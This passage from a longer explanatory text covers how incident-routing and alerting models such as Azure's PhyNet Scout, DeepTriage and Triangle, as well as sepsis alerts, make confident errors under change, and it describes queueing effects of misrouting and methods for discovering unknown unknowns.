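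The PhyNet Scout first searches the incident's text for the names of switches, servers and clusters. If it finds none, the incident goes through the old routing process. Otherwise, a selector model uses the wording to classify the incident as familiar or unfamiliar. A random forest handles familiar incidents, using monitoring data on the named equipment from the previous two hours.

Unfamiliar or rare incidents go to a fallback model, which is based on the idea that when a team's equipment causes an incident, its readings usually shift from one stable pattern to another. If the incident names only a few devices, the fallback assigns it to PhyNet if it finds even one such shift or error. If the incident concerns a whole cluster, some readings will shift for harmless reasons, so a second random forest predicts whether the combination of shifts indicates a failure.

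Both routes use information from outside the ticket, which the help desk's router does not have. A Scout for the Network team could distinguish two tickets with the same wording by checking whether an employee who cannot sign in has a working connection. The selector would be less useful, because it measures familiarity by wording and would treat an Identity ticket as a familiar kind.

In the main test, 97.5% of the incidents the Scout attributed to PhyNet were PhyNet's responsibility, and it found 97.7% of PhyNet's incidents. The figures for the existing process were 87.2% and 91.9%. However, the researchers divided the incidents into training and test sets at random, so the Scout was trained on incidents from the same months as the test incidents. Such a test reveals little about how well a model performs after later changes. The estimates of time saved are also hypothetical, because the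 researchers recorded the Scout's answers but did not act on them.

If a monitoring system fails, the Scout's software replaces the missing reading with its average from the training data. This can hide the failure, as the redesigned form did when it entered "head office" for everyone. In another test, the researchers removed 30% of the monitoring systems, and the Scout's overall score fell by 1% on average and by less than 8% in the worst case. But they retrained the Scout after each removal, so the test doesn't cover the period when a monitoring system has failed and the Scout still relies on it.

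### A new type of incident and weeks at 50% accuracy

Tests in date order are more informative about change. Gao and colleagues retrained the Scout every 10, 20, 30 or 60 days and tracked its F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (how often a "yes" is right) with recall $R$ (the share of the team's incidents that the model finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

When the Scout was retrained every 10 days, its F1 score could stay above 0.9. In October and November, a new type of incident kept recurring, and the Scout at first consistently misclassified it. The versions retrained most often soon learned to classify it correctly, while the others continued to make mistakes.

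This shows a change causing the same error repeatedly until retraining. It's unclear whether the errors were unknown unknowns, because the researchers give no confidence scores for these incidents. The fallback model was meant for new incidents like these but evidently didn't prevent the errors. Either the selector classified the incidents as familiar, or the fallback model got them wrong too.

Microsoft later deployed the Scout to make suggestions to the people who routed incidents. Over two years, there were a few weeks when its accuracy dropped to 50%, no better than a coin toss, despite frequent retraining. Most incidents were not PhyNet's responsibility, so always answering "no" would probably have been more accurate.

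Gao and colleagues attribute the low accuracy in those weeks to concept drift but don't say what changed or how confident the Scout was. The published accuracy doesn't show whether its confidence scores also fell to about 0.5, which would have correctly reflected its uncertainty, or stayed near 0.95, which would mean many of its answers were unknown unknowns.

Each of the Scout's suggestions came with advice to disregard it if the Scout's confidence was below 0.8. Operators didn't read this advice and complained about mistakes made at around 0.5 confidence. Those mistakes were known unknowns that people treated as ordinary answers. The help desk's software enforces its threshold, but Azure's threshold was only a sentence in a message, so a wrong decision based on the Scout's advice isn't evidence that the Scout was overconfident.

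Some later training data was also mislabeled, because the incident system recorded the team that closed an incident, which was not always the team that had found the cause. Some of the Scout's correct answers therefore counted as errors. Retraining gave extra weight to past errors, so the model would put particular emphasis on learning these wrong labels. The help desk risks the same problem when Network staff close Identity tickets.

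### From suggestions to automatic routing

*DeepTriage* (Pham, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes another Azure system, in use since October 2017, that covered thousands of teams. The system combined 16 models and suggested five teams for each incident, and an engineer usually chose among them. After training on six months of incidents, it reached an F1 score of 82.9% on the following three days, but its first choice alone performed only modestly.

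A wrong first choice matters little if an engineer can pick the right team from the other four suggestions. If the software acts on its first choice automatically, the same error becomes a misrouting, even though the model hasn't changed. Pham and colleagues planned automatic transfers for cases where the model was highly confident, and recognised that nobody would then be there to correct its choice.

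Azure's teams changed often. One engineer complained that reorganisations changed teams' responsibilities so often that it was hard to find the right team. DeepTriage gave recent incidents more weight, and its developers retrained it periodically. For new teams, it relied more on searching for similar past incidents, which needs less training data. The published tests don't compare DeepTriage's accuracy or confidence before and after a reorganisation.

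Some Azure teams also resolved incidents that belonged to other teams, and Microsoft added a separate field for the responsible team. At the help desk, such a field could keep the 6 Identity tickets that Network closes each day from entering the training data as Network tickets, if technicians filled it in correctly.

Pham and colleagues also state that misrouting makes incidents last 10 times as long, but they took this figure from earlier research on a large commercial cloud.

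Microsoft's newer Triangle system uses language-model agents that stand in for engineering teams. The paper *Triangle*, by Yu, Fang and colleagues, illustrates the need for it with a sign-in problem on Mac computers that went through three teams. One agent rewrites the incident in standard terms, and another uses past incidents and descriptions of each team's work to pick several candidate teams. Each candidate team's agent then searches its team's logs for relevant events and shares what it finds. The agents then vote for a team. If none wins a majority, the process repeats with other candidates and the new information, for up to five rounds.

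The table shows results for six services after deployment. Time to engage is the time from the first report until the incident reaches the right team. The researchers compared the three months before deployment with the three months after.

| Service team | Incidents assigned to the right team | Fall in average time to engage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 18% |
| B | 82% | 91% |
| C | 96% | 48% |
| D | 64% | 72% |
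| E | 96% | 61% |
| F | 97% | 67% |

The abstract of *Triangle* (2025) gives only the best figures, 97% and 91%, which come from different teams. Teams with higher accuracy did not necessarily save more time. Team D had the lowest accuracy but the second-largest saving, perhaps because its earlier manual process was slow. The study had no comparison group, so other changes during those six months may have contributed to the savings.

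In a separate test on past incidents, Triangle found the right team for 54.7% of incidents within one round and 91.7% within five. Without the search through team logs, the five-round figure fell to 65.8%. This supports the view that a router sometimes needs facts that aren't in the ticket.

Yu and colleagues report votes but no confidence scores, so we can't tell which of Triangle's errors were confident. Agreement between agents is also weak evidence that they are right if they all rely on the same outdated team descriptions. Yu and colleagues point out that when a team's responsibilities change, someone only has to update its description. That is easier than retraining a classifier, but people can still forget to do it, and vague descriptions were a common cause of errors. If nobody had written a description for the new Identity team, no agent would represent it.

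By January 2025, according to Microsoft, six teams used a simpler version in which each team's agent only accepted or rejected incidents. The agents were 90% accurate, and one team's time to mitigation fell by 38%. An engineer reviewed the incidents that an agent accepted, but a rejected incident could go straight to another team, so a wrong rejection might go unnoticed until that team opened the incident.

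A later Azure system gives a reason for each assignment. Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Triage*, break past decisions into reasoning steps that the system can reuse in new combinations. They report that it has run for more than six months, with accuracy 10 percentage points higher and shorter times to mitigation. A reason can help the receiving team spot a mistake, but the reasoning behind an old decision can go out of date when responsibilities change.

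### How misrouted tickets lengthen a queue

The Azure studies measure how long incidents take, but not how one misrouted incident delays the others in a team's queue. The simplest way to estimate this is a standard queueing model called M/M/1. It assumes that:

- tickets arrive independently of one another, at a constant average rate;
- handling times vary at random, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution);
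- the team works on one ticket at a time, in order of arrival;
- nobody gives up waiting, and the queue can grow to any length;
- the rates stay the same long enough for the queue to settle.

If a team can handle $\mu$ tickets a day and receives $\lambda$, the average time from a ticket's arrival to its completion is

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

Suppose the Network team can handle 100 tickets a day and receives 80. The average time is 1/20 of a day, or 24 minutes of an eight-hour day. The 15 misrouted Identity tickets raise arrivals to 95 a day, and the average time rises to 1/5 of a day, or 96 minutes. Arrivals have grown by only 19%, but the average time has quadrupled because spare capacity has fallen from 20 tickets a day to 5.

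Most of the extra waiting falls on employees whose tickets went to the right team. Those 80 employees each wait 72 minutes longer, which adds up to 96 hours. The 15 employees with misrouted tickets spend a combined 24 hours in Network's queue and then still have to wait for Identity. A per-misrouting estimate that counts only the misrouted ticket therefore leaves out four-fifths of the extra time.

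The delay also builds slowly. A standard measure of how long such a queue takes to settle is $1/(\sqrt{\mu}-\sqrt{\lambda})^2$, which is 0.9 days at 80 tickets a day and about 16 days at 95. The manager would therefore see only part of the eventual delay in the first week after the launch.

The fourfold increase assumes that a misrouted ticket takes as long to handle as any other. In practice, a technician may recognise an Identity ticket at once or spend hours looking for a connection fault that doesn't exist. To allow for this, let $S$ be the handling time of a ticket and $\rho$ the share of the team's time taken up by work. The average wait before a technician starts on a ticket is then

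$$W_q = \frac{\lambda\,E[S^2]}{2(1-\rho)}$$

where $E[S^2]$ is the average of the squared handling times. Adding the time to handle an ordinary ticket gives the last column of the table.

| Time spent on each misrouted ticket | Share of capacity in use | Average time for a Network ticket |
|---|---|---|
| No misrouted tickets | 80% | 24 minutes |
| One-fifth of the usual time | 83% | 28 minutes |
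| Half the usual time | 87.5% | 37 minutes |
| The usual time | 95% | 96 minutes |
| Twice the usual time | 110% | Keeps growing |

If technicians can recognise misrouted tickets quickly, the launch causes hardly any extra delay. If each misrouted ticket takes twice the usual time, the team falls behind by the equivalent of 10 ordinary tickets every day, and after 20 working days the backlog is about 200 tickets. Once the desk corrects the router, the team has spare capacity for only 20 tickets a day, so it needs another 10 working days to catch up.

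If Network's technicians return a misrouted ticket to the router instead of sending it to Identity, the router sends it straight back to Network. If each misrouted ticket came back once, Network's arrivals would rise from 95 to 110 a day, more than it can handle. The drinks maker's surplus cans may have piled up through a similar loop.

These waiting times come from a model, not a real help desk. A real team has several people, handles urgent tickets first and can work overtime. If several people shared one queue, tickets would wait less time than the model predicts at the same load, but waits would still rise steeply as the team approached its capacity.

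### Transfers between tiers

Many support organisations have tiers. The first answers common questions, the second consists of specialists, and the third may include the engineers who built the product. An escalation passes a ticket to someone with more expertise or authority. A transfer from the Network team to the Identity team at the same tier is not an escalation. If neither team accepts the ticket and a manager has to decide, the ticket has been escalated.

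Some escalations are automatic. Pham and colleagues describe how Azure's incident system contacts an on-call engineer about a serious incident and, if that person doesn't respond, contacts a second one. This kind of escalation can happen even if the incident went to the right team.

Nearly a third of the customer-reported incidents in the study changed teams, many of them more than twice. Even a perfect router could not remove all these transfers, because some internal teams have no direct contact with customers and must communicate through another team.

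Transfers can also add useful information to an incident report. Gao and colleagues found that customers often leave out details that engineers need, and that the first teams to investigate add them. For customer-reported incidents, the Scout worked best after at least two teams had investigated. A help desk that tried to eliminate all transfers might lose some of this information.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI services with those in its other cloud services between June 2020 and February 2024. Incidents in the AI services took 72% longer to mitigate on average, at 1.12 time units compared with 0.65 for the others. Microsoft doesn't disclose the length of a unit.

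The researchers partly attribute the delay to reassignment. People reported 38.3% of the incidents in AI services but only 13.7% of those in other services. Of the AI incidents that people reported, 14.3% changed teams, compared with 9.3% of those that monitors detected. These figures can explain only a little of the difference in duration. If both reassignment rates also applied to the other services, and each reassigned incident took 10 times as long as one that stayed with its first team, the higher share of human reports would make the average AI incident last about 6% longer. The actual difference was 72%.

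The kind of repair needed probably matters more. Chen and colleagues found that improvised fixes resolved 54.7% of incidents in other services but only 22.4% in AI services, which more often needed slower repairs. AI incidents also took longer to mitigate in every category of repair.

The incidents in this study were faults in AI services, not mistakes by an AI router. In 14.5% of the serious incidents examined in detail, the service returned results normally, but the model's output was poor or a content filter had malfunctioned. These incidents resemble confident errors, and users often had to report them because the software had not signalled a failure. The study gives no confidence scores for the outputs, and causes ranged from coding mistakes to worn-out processors, so it does not show how many incidents were caused by a model's outdated knowledge.

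### Repeat contacts

A repeat contact is a second request from the same person about the same unsolved problem. At the help desk, an employee who is still waiting may write "cannot sign in" again. The router sends the second ticket to Network too, and Network's queue grows.

If a share $r$ of employees with misrouted tickets write again, and each repeat ticket is as likely as the first to lead to another, Network receives

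$$\frac{15}{1-r}$$

misrouted tickets a day. If one employee in five writes again, that makes 18.75 a day. Under the M/M/1 assumptions, the average time for a ticket rises to 0.8 days, or 16 times what it was before the launch. If one in four writes again, Network receives 100 tickets a day in total, which uses all its capacity, and the queue never settles. In reality, more people would probably write again as waits got longer, so the share would not stay fixed.

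The desk can reduce this effect by merging duplicate tickets, which Zhao and colleagues describe as one of the first steps in triage, but it should still count each one as a complaint. A second ticket from the same employee within a week suggests that the first did not reach anyone who could help, and the desk would see it even if Network never reported the misrouting. As with Starbucks' stock counts, the people affected may know about the error well before the manager does.

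### Alert floods and sepsis warnings

An alert flood occurs when a system produces more warnings than people can deal with. Hospitals use models to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) measured how often the widely used Epic Sepsis Model raised alerts as the COVID-19 pandemic began. It counted an alert when a patient's score reached 6, at most once per patient per day.

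The table gives average daily totals across the 24 hospitals for selected weeks. The researchers aligned the hospitals by the date of the first COVID-19 case, which is the start of week 0.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
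| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, patient numbers fell by 35% while alerts rose by 43%. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts, and the university paused the alerts in April 2020.

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which explains part of the increase in the share of patients with alerts. If none of the 3,525 patients missing from the later count would have triggered an alert, the other 6,634 would still have produced 953 alerts, a rate of 14%. The remaining increase to 21% must come from sicker patients arriving, from the model responding differently to COVID-19, or from both.

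Wong and colleagues show that the patients and the alerts changed, but not that errors increased, because they did not measure the model's accuracy. They also don't show that the model was highly confident, because an alert means only that a score reached the threshold. They note that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are short of time.

A model can also produce many false alerts when nothing has changed. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* covers 31,951 hospital stays, with sepsis in 1,049 of them. At the chosen threshold, the model gave six false alerts for every true one. Sepsis was rare, so even a modest rate of false alerts among patients without it produced many more false alerts than true ones.

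An alert prompts a clinician to look at a patient, so a false alert is more like an unnecessary deferral than an unknown unknown. Missed cases are more like the help desk's confident errors. In the same evaluation, the model missed 38% of the stays with sepsis, about 400 patients, whose scores never reached the threshold. Pausing the alerts, as Michigan did, spares staff the false ones but also stops the correct ones.

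## How people find confident errors

A help desk that reviews only its deferred tickets reads 100 a day and never sees the 17 misrouted sign-in tickets, because the router gives each of those 17 a confidence score of 0.95. Hiring more reviewers for the deferred tickets would not change that. Someone also has to check tickets that have not been flagged as doubtful, and the main question is how to choose them.

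### Random audits

The simplest method is to choose at random. Suppose a checker finds out each day what was really wrong in 20 of the 915 automatically routed tickets. The chance that the 20 include at least one of the 15 new errors is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{900}{20}}{\binom{915}{20}} \approx 0.28$$

so one turns up every three or four days on average. On its own it means little, because the router already misrouted 3% of its tickets before the launch. The checker found an average of 0.6 errors a day then and finds 0.9 now. To have an 80% chance of noticing the rise from 3.0% to 4.6%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the desk would have to check about 825 tickets. That takes 41 working days, during which the new errors cost more than 15,000 units.

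Grouping the same results by wording makes the errors much easier to detect. After 20 days the checker has examined 400 tickets. About 24 of them say "cannot sign in", and about 7 of those went to the wrong team, compared with the 1.2 errors the scores predict. If the true error rate were 5%, a group this size would have 7 or more errors only about once in 8,000 cases, so the result would stand out even if the desk compared 500 such groups.

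The desk could also use all 20 checks on a different group each day. If the tickets fall into 17 groups of about 55, the checker reaches the sign-in tickets after nine days on average and finds about 6 errors where the scores predict 1. This works only if the groups match the blind spot. If the tickets were grouped by office, the same errors would be spread thinly over every group.

Random checks are impractical for finding very rare errors. As Attenberg and colleagues point out, hate speech is so rare on the web that if a classifier is right on 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, a checker has to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the classifier labeled harmless. Unlike directed searches, though, random checks give a fair estimate of overall accuracy, whatever has changed.

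### Paying people to beat the model

Attenberg and colleagues paid online workers to submit web pages that their model would get wrong. The researchers needed several attempts to get the incentives right. At first, workers earned one cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each error, but they had to wait minutes or hours for a trusted person to judge the page. When the researchers began showing the model's answer immediately, workers mostly submitted the errors that were easiest to find, which were harmless pages that the model had flagged. Some sent in random pages and insisted that the model was wrong.

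The final version, Beat the Machine, had separate tasks for the two kinds of error and paid a bonus proportional to the model's confidence. It paid the full 50 cents for a hateful page that the model had passed with nearly 100% confidence, and less for one passed with 75% confidence.

The researchers compared this with a common kind of audit, which takes equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence. For adult content, the audit found errors in 16% of the pages checked, while workers found them in more than 25% of the pages they submitted. For hate speech, the figures were 9% and 27%. The model had passed a quarter of the errors the workers found with 100% confidence, while most of the errors the audit found were on pages the model was unsure about. The workers' percentages describe pages they chose to submit, so they do not measure how often the model errs in ordinary use.

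With this method, people can look for errors as soon as they learn that something has changed. An employee who had heard about the new sign-in service could test the router on the day of the launch. The judge would need to know the cause of a real fault, though, because the words "cannot sign in" alone don't determine the right answer.

*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes a method that gives workers more help. It derives simple rules that approximate the model's confident answers and asks workers to contradict them. Anyone who knew about the launch would see the weakness in a rule such as "sign-in problems go to Network".

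### Searching groups of similar cases

Lakkaraju and colleagues use an algorithm to choose the cases, and people supply only the right answers. The algorithm first divides the model's confident answers into groups, each with a short description such as "contains 'sign in' and scores above 0.9". It gives priority to groups whose members have similar features and confidence, and adds groups until they cover every case.

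The algorithm then has to decide which group to check next. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. The algorithm checks one case from each group and from then on picks the group with the highest value of

$$\bar{u}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar{u}_i$ is the average reward from group $i$ so far, $n_i$ is the number of checks in that group and $n$ is the number of checks in all. The second term is a bonus for groups with few checks. Lakkaraju and colleagues also subtract the cost of each check from the reward and discount a group's older results as its unchecked cases run out. The table leaves out both refinements and counts each error as 1.

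| Group | Checks | Errors | Average reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cannot sign in" | 6 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| Printer faults | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Keyboard requests | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

The algorithm checks a keyboard request next, because two correct answers are little evidence that the group is safe. If the answers to the next two keyboard requests are also correct, the algorithm returns to the sign-in tickets.

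The researchers tried this on four data sets, where they could check 20% of the confident answers. In three of them, they created the blind spot by removing cases from the training data, such as every dog that was not black. In the fourth, they trained a model on reviews of electronics and tested it on reviews of books. Their bandit came closest to the best possible choices on the first three data sets. On the book reviews, a standard bandit that steadily discounts all older results did slightly better.

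None of these data sets changed during the search. At the help desk, sign-in tickets checked before the launch would have looked safe. The researchers' discount would not correct this, because it depends on how many cases are left in a group, not on how old the checks are. The desk would have to discard old results or restart the search after each change. The search also needs features that distinguish the errors. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that without such features it could do no better than blind search. The words "cannot sign in" are enough to identify the group, but not the individual Identity tickets within it.

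A bandit that has found a group full of errors tends to stay there. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, object that another error of a familiar kind is worth less than the first of a new kind. They value a set $S$ of discovered errors by how much of the data it "covers":

$$U = \sum_x \hat{P}_x \, \max_{q \in S} \text{sim}(x,q)$$

Here $\hat{P}_x$ is the model's confidence on case $x$, and sim measures similarity from 0 to 1. Suppose the desk has both the sign-in problem and the redesigned form that sends Lisbon's keyboard requests to head office. If identical tickets have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs have 0, the first sign-in error adds 55 × 0.95, or about 52 points. A second sign-in error adds nothing. The first misrouted keyboard request adds 60 × 0.97, or about 58 points.

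This search starts from the model's confidence, so a ticket classified with 0.95 confidence is given a 5% chance of being wrong. It checks the ticket with the highest expected gain, then revises the estimate for that ticket's group. The table compares this search with the bandit and with a similar search that is given the location of every error in advance.

| Test data | Gain over the bandit | Share of the value reached with full knowledge |
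|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective sentences about films | 24% | 63% |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 43% | 59% |
| Book reviews, after training on electronics | 42% | 74% |
| Cats and dogs, with no black cats in training | 46% | 48% |

Bansal and Weld measured the gains with their own metric, which the bandit was not built to maximise. A weakness of this metric is that finding one sign-in error earns credit for all 55 tickets, including the 38 that went to the right team. Before the launch, finding either of the 2 expected errors would have earned 38 points, even though the router was perfectly calibrated.

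### Answers that a small change can overturn

Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, judged search methods by the ratio of errors found to errors expected from the model's confidence scores. They also proposed their own method, based on the assumption that if a tiny change to an image can overturn a confident answer, the answer probably depends on a fragile cue.

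For each image, the search starts with a heavily altered copy that the model classifies differently. It moves the copy step by step towards the original, as long as the model's answer stays different. The remaining pixel difference is roughly the smallest change that overturns the original answer. Confident answers usually take larger changes to overturn, so the researchers fit a curve of the change expected at each level of confidence. People then check the images that fall furthest below the curve.

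Bennette and colleagues ran each search 1,000 times, with 2,000 confident answers and 50 checks per run. On cats and dogs, their search found about four times as many errors as the confidence scores predicted after 20 checks, and still more than twice as many after 50. The earlier bandit and coverage searches found only about as many as predicted, both there and on pictures of footwear. On portraits that the researchers had converted from colour to grey, the earlier searches found up to nearly twice as many as predicted, but random checking did about as well. All the searches covered the data about equally widely, so in these tests the bandit did not get stuck as Bansal and Weld had feared.

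These results are good evidence that the earlier searches can look productive just because they pick less confident answers. But the smallest change, like the router's score, would be the same for "cannot sign in" before and after the launch, so this search can find answers based on weak cues but not outdated answers.

### Where people and models disagree

In CATS4ML, Google's contest to find photographs that models get wrong, entrants scored a point when human raters disagreed with the average score of several models (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021, *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*). *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo, 2023) reports that ten people submitted 10,668 different pairs of image and label.

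Raters could not clearly settle 4,104 of the pairs, or 38%, even with up to 33 ratings for each. The share was 87% for the label "coach" and 8% for "chopsticks". A model that confidently calls somebody a coach may be overconfident, but nobody can mark its answer as simply wrong if people cannot agree on the right one. The collection of photographs was also fixed, so entrants could find confusing pictures but not labels that had become outdated.

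Han, Dong and Demartini also use disagreement between the model and people, but retrain the model after each round. In *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, they trained a classifier on images of birds, zebras and trains, then tested it on images that also included aeroplanes, giraffes and clocks. The classifier labelled one aeroplane a bird with 0.999 confidence.

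For each image that received a confident answer, researchers ranked the other images by their similarity to it, once using the model's features and once using the nouns in human-written captions. A large difference between the rankings suggested that the model was grouping the image by the wrong features. The researchers labelled the 100 most suspicious images, added them to the training data, retrained the model and repeated the process.

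When Han and colleagues added only images from the three missing classes, accuracy rose from 0.46 to 0.83 by the fifth round. Without knowing in advance which classes were missing, they needed ten rounds to reach 0.82. The model's average confidence in its wrong answers about the missing classes started at 0.785 and fell significantly over the next few rounds, so many of the remaining errors became known unknowns. Han and colleagues' method found more confident errors than the bandit and coverage searches did. However, the coverage search improved the model more up to about 500 labels, because it chose a more balanced set of images.

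This method suits new categories, since people can describe things that are not on the model's list. Collecting five captions for every image would be expensive, but help desk technicians already write similar notes when they close a ticket. If two tickets say "cannot sign in", one note may mention a loose cable and the other an expired security code. Comparing those notes could separate the Identity tickets, although Han and colleagues tested only images.

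Galici, Käser and colleagues (2023), in *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident*, looked for confident errors that nobody had planted. Their models used online activity in six university courses to predict which students would fail. They give the hypothetical example of a model trained mainly on students who already knew the mathematics. Among those students, spending little time on videos was a sign of success, so the model would confidently predict that a struggling student who gave up on the videos would pass, and the student would get no help.

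An instructor who knew the student's background could recognise that error, but a search of the activity records alone could not explain it. Galici and colleagues also name changes to a course as a cause. But they divided students at random within each course, so their tests provide little evidence about changes from one year to the next.

### Automated searches of language models

Language models can answer questions on so many subjects that people cannot choose all the test cases by hand. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated search for errors using 28.8 million paragraphs of Wikipedia. The search starts with 40 paragraphs from a range of subjects. The model under test answers multiple-choice questions about each one, written by another language model. When the tested model gets more than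 half the questions on a paragraph wrong, the search looks for paragraphs with similar content. It drops lines of search that stop producing errors and continues until the budget runs out.

Eight models had an average error rate of 38% on Song and colleagues' questions, compared with 30% on the same number of questions from an earlier tool, AutoBencher. Five students checked 1,000 of the new questions and confirmed every answer against the source paragraph. Song and colleagues also report finding about 40 times as many errors as a second tool, but that figure is hard to interpret because they compared failed paragraphs with failed tasks.

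The search counts wrong answers at any level of confidence, so a user looking for unknown unknowns would also have to record how confident the model was. To find errors caused by changes in the world, the search should use recently revised paragraphs. For example, the shop that shortened its refund period could generate questions from each new policy page and put them to its chatbot before the policy takes effect.

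Asking a model to check its own answers is less promising. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often fail to correct mistakes in their own output, even when they can correct the same mistakes coming from someone else. The average failure rate was 64.5%, and the rate for Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, was 41.4%. Presenting an answer as another person's work may therefore help with slips in reasoning, but it would not help with the refund period, because the model would still have no newer information about the policy.

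### What daily operations reveal

A help desk also learns about errors from work it does anyway. A ticket gets its final label only when a team closes it, but a transfer between teams can be a sign of an error within hours.

Suppose that of the 15 Identity tickets about sign-in each day, Network closes 6 and passes on the other 9. If it also passes on the 2 old errors, transfers of sign-in tickets rise from 2 a day to 11, an increase that would almost never happen by chance. The desk could also find the problem without guessing the right wording, because Identity is not on the router's list. A daily report of automatically routed tickets that ended up with an unlisted team would contain 9 on the first day.

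Counting transfers is much faster than waiting for technicians to complain, because the software records each one. The count still misses the 6 tickets that Network closes. Some transfers are a normal part of diagnosis, as at Azure, so the desk should compare each count with its usual level.

Complaints reveal errors that hurt customers better than errors that benefit them. Customers will object if the shop's chatbot wrongly refuses refunds, but they have no reason to say anything if it wrongly grants refunds under the old 30-day policy. A drop in complaints can therefore mean that the errors have started to benefit customers.

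Notice of a planned change is the only one of these signals that can arrive before the first error. The team launching the sign-in service knows the date, the new team's name and roughly what employees will write when something fails. With that information, the desk can run sample tickets through the router a week before the launch and see it assign them to Network with 0.95 confidence. The desk can also plan to ask about 10 of the 55 sign-in tickets on the first day, which has a 97% chance of revealing at least one that belongs to Identity.

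The notice has to reach the people who run the model in time, which did not always happen with new products at Starbucks. Fraudsters don't announce what they change, and people may not think a change of supplier or a slow shift in customers' habits is important enough to announce. The desk therefore still needs audits and transfer counts.

### From a discovery to a repair

Once the desk knows about the sign-in tickets, it can write a routing rule, defer them to a person or retrain the router. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest using the short description of a group directly as a rule to stop the model from handling those cases. At the desk, such a rule would send every "cannot sign in" ticket to a person.

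If reviewers have to ask the employee which service failed, each review costs 8 units and deferral costs 440 units a day, slightly more than the 425 units the misroutings cost. Deferral is still useful for a week or two, because each review also produces a reliable label, but it is a poor permanent solution.

A rule based on the text would be worse, because it would send all 55 tickets to Identity and misroute 40 of them. If the ticket form had a field for the sign-in service, a rule could send the 15 new tickets to Identity and leave the rest with Network, which would bring the desk back to 2 errors a day.

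Retraining takes more care than it might seem to. Suppose the desk keeps 125 working days of old sign-in tickets, 5,000 in all, of which 4,750 belonged to Network. After $d$ days of correctly labelled new tickets, Network's share of the training data is

$$\frac{4{,}750 + 38d}{5{,}000 + 55d}$$

The share falls below the 0.80 threshold only after another 125 days. Until then, a router that matched its training data would keep sending every sign-in ticket to Network without review. If the desk removes the old sign-in tickets, the share is 0.69 from the start.

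Training only on the discovered errors would cause the opposite problem. Every example would pair "cannot sign in" with Identity, so the router could learn to send all 55 tickets there. The training data need both the errors found by the search and similar tickets that the router got right. Attenberg and colleagues warn more generally that giving extra weight to a model's biggest mistakes can ruin some kinds of model, although it greatly improves others.

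The labels can be wrong too. Suppose the checker in the random audit misjudges 5% of tickets. In 20 tickets a day, the checker will report on average about 0.87 real misroutings and 0.95 false ones, so over half of the reported errors will be false. If the desk trains the router on them, the router will learn new mistakes.

Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest asking several people to label the same case. If three people are each right 85% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. But three people who read only "cannot sign in" will all choose Network for the same reason, and their agreement will make a wrong label look reliable. A technician who has fixed the fault is a better source than any number of people who have only read the description.

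The desk can test the repair with another 20 checks, all on new sign-in tickets. If the new field on the form works, the checker should find about one misrouting. If employees often leave the field blank or choose the wrong service, the number will be closer to the 6 expected before the repair.
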